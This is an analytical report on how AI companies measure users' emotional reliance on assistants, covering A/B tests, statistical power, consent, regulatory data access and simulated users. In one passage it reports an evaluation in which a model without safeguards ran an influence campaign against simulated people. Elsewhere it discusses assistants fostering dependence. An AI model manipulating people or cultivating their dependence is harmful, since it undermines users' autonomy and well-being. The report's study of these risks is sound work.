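OpenAI does not appear to have published an updated attachment rate since. It warned that its definitions and methods would change, so later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. A drop from 0.15% to 0.10% could mean fewer attached users or a stricter definition. The company could find out which by applying the old and new methods to the same week's conversations. It could also publish the share of flagged users it had also flagged the month before, which would show whether attachment is mostly brief or lasting.

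Most of OpenAI's later figures describe the model's replies. OpenAI now includes emotional reliance in its standard testing before a release, and for GPT-5.1 it also measured replies in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at random. It reported with high statistical confidence that GPT-5.1 Thinking gave fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance than its predecessor. GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to give more than its predecessor, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in that result.

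The low confidence is unsurprising because these conversations are so rare. Suppose each version sends a million messages, of which 300 (0.03%) are in conversations that suggest attachment. If 30 of those 300 are bad replies for one version and 40 for the other, the second version's failure rate is a third higher, but the difference of 10 is only about 1.2 times its standard error. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant anyway and continued to investigate. The addendum sets no threshold at which worse results on emotional reliance would have stopped the release.

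Even so, these tests show that OpenAI can already do much of what a long-term trial requires, since it assigns models to real users at random. To learn how the models affect those users, it would need to keep the groups separate for longer and ask consenting participants how they were doing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecast that disallowed mental-health replies would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of conversation turns. OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories, so the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also reported in 2026 that the voice model GPT-Live-1 scored 0.91 out of 1 on deliberately difficult invented prompts about emotional reliance, compared with 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 on hard cases involving users under 18, though OpenAI says such scores do not estimate how often problems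 occur in normal use.

These are useful tests of whether a model follows the company's rules. But a model could pass all of them and still make people more dependent by being so helpful that they stop asking anyone else.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating, and one on manipulation. In the manipulation test, a version of the model without safeguards ran an influence campaign against simulated people. The model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had become too easy to tell strong models apart and the targets were not human. The test also concerns people who might misuse Claude to influence others, so it provides little evidence about Claude's effect on its own users.

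Companies have more information about users than they publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, which shows that the company can track use over long periods and release the results in aggregate. Other findings have come out through leaks. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* report on a document from an OpenAI employee. According to the document, users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships or other problems between people.

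### Consent and access

Phang and colleagues, whose platform study mostly used OpenAI's own records, argue that a company should tell users about any experiment on emotional well-being and include only those who opt in. Informed consent matters most when researchers are looking for psychological harm, but the people at greatest risk may be the least willing to join. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 10,000 of the users who agree to take part and 10 in 10,000 of those who refuse. If a fifth of users agree, the rate among all users is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.2 in 10,000, about eight times what the study would find.

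Studies should still require consent, even though volunteers may differ from other users, because people should be told when they are being exposed to a possible harm. A company can reduce the problem of unrepresentative volunteers by making the study easy to join and comparing participants' use with overall statistics for other users. If volunteers use the assistant much less at night or for emotional support than other users do, for example, the company should not apply the study's conclusions to all users.

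Measuring these effects is harder for outside researchers because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, private companies own most of the long-term conversation data. Researchers can ask users to donate their histories, run their own trials, or work with a company on its terms. None of these methods lets them check a company's claim about all its users.

The European Union's Digital Services Act helps a little by letting approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, including serious harm to mental well-being. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025. The rules apply only to services that the European Commission has designated, so access to an assistant's records depends on whether a designation covers all of the assistant, only a part such as its search feature, or none of it. The law gives access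 to data a company already holds and does not require the company to survey users or maintain a holdout.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027. As enacted, it requires the reports to include the number of times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous year and its procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. This will make some information public, but the figure will be a count of referrals, not people. A rise could mean that more users were in crisis or that the operator had become better at detecting crises. The reports do not have to cover emotional dependence or changes in belief.

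### Simulated users

Given these obstacles, companies may be tempted to replace human participants with language models that simulate users. Such tests are cheap and fast, and they let researchers study a model that might harm a real person. OpenAI said in February 2026 that it was developing tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

Mitchell and colleagues see a place for tests with simulated users but describe serious weaknesses. Most simulations cover only a few sessions, and longer ones tend to drift into unrealistic situations. Simulated users may follow stereotypes about the people they represent, and it is hard to keep their personalities consistent while their circumstances change. They are also unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that is missing from their training data.

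Simulated users also cannot make up the sample sizes calculated above, because the calculation assumes a random sample of the people concerned. Finding no harm in 30,000 simulated users does not show that the rate among people is below one in 10,000. If the model simulating them never becomes dependent, none of the 30,000 will, whatever the rate among people.

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.6 avoid part of this problem by starting from real conversations. The company took past conversations with GPT-5.5, from users who allow their data to be used for model improvement, and had GPT-5.6 write a new final reply to each. OpenAI tested the method by using it to reproduce GPT-5.5's replies, and the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of about 1.2. This is a good way to check before a release whether a model will give more bad replies. But the conversations took place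 with the old model and end at the new reply, so the method cannot show how people would respond to months of conversation with the new model.

Researchers could test how far to trust simulated users by having them repeat a trial that real people have already completed. In the four-week trial of warm and cool models, for instance, attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, and people came to like the warm models less while becoming sadder to leave them. If simulated users that had not seen these results reproduced both patterns, researchers would have some reason to use them to choose which versions to test on people next. If they instead liked the warmest model best and never tired of it, they would be a poor guide to what happens after the first week.
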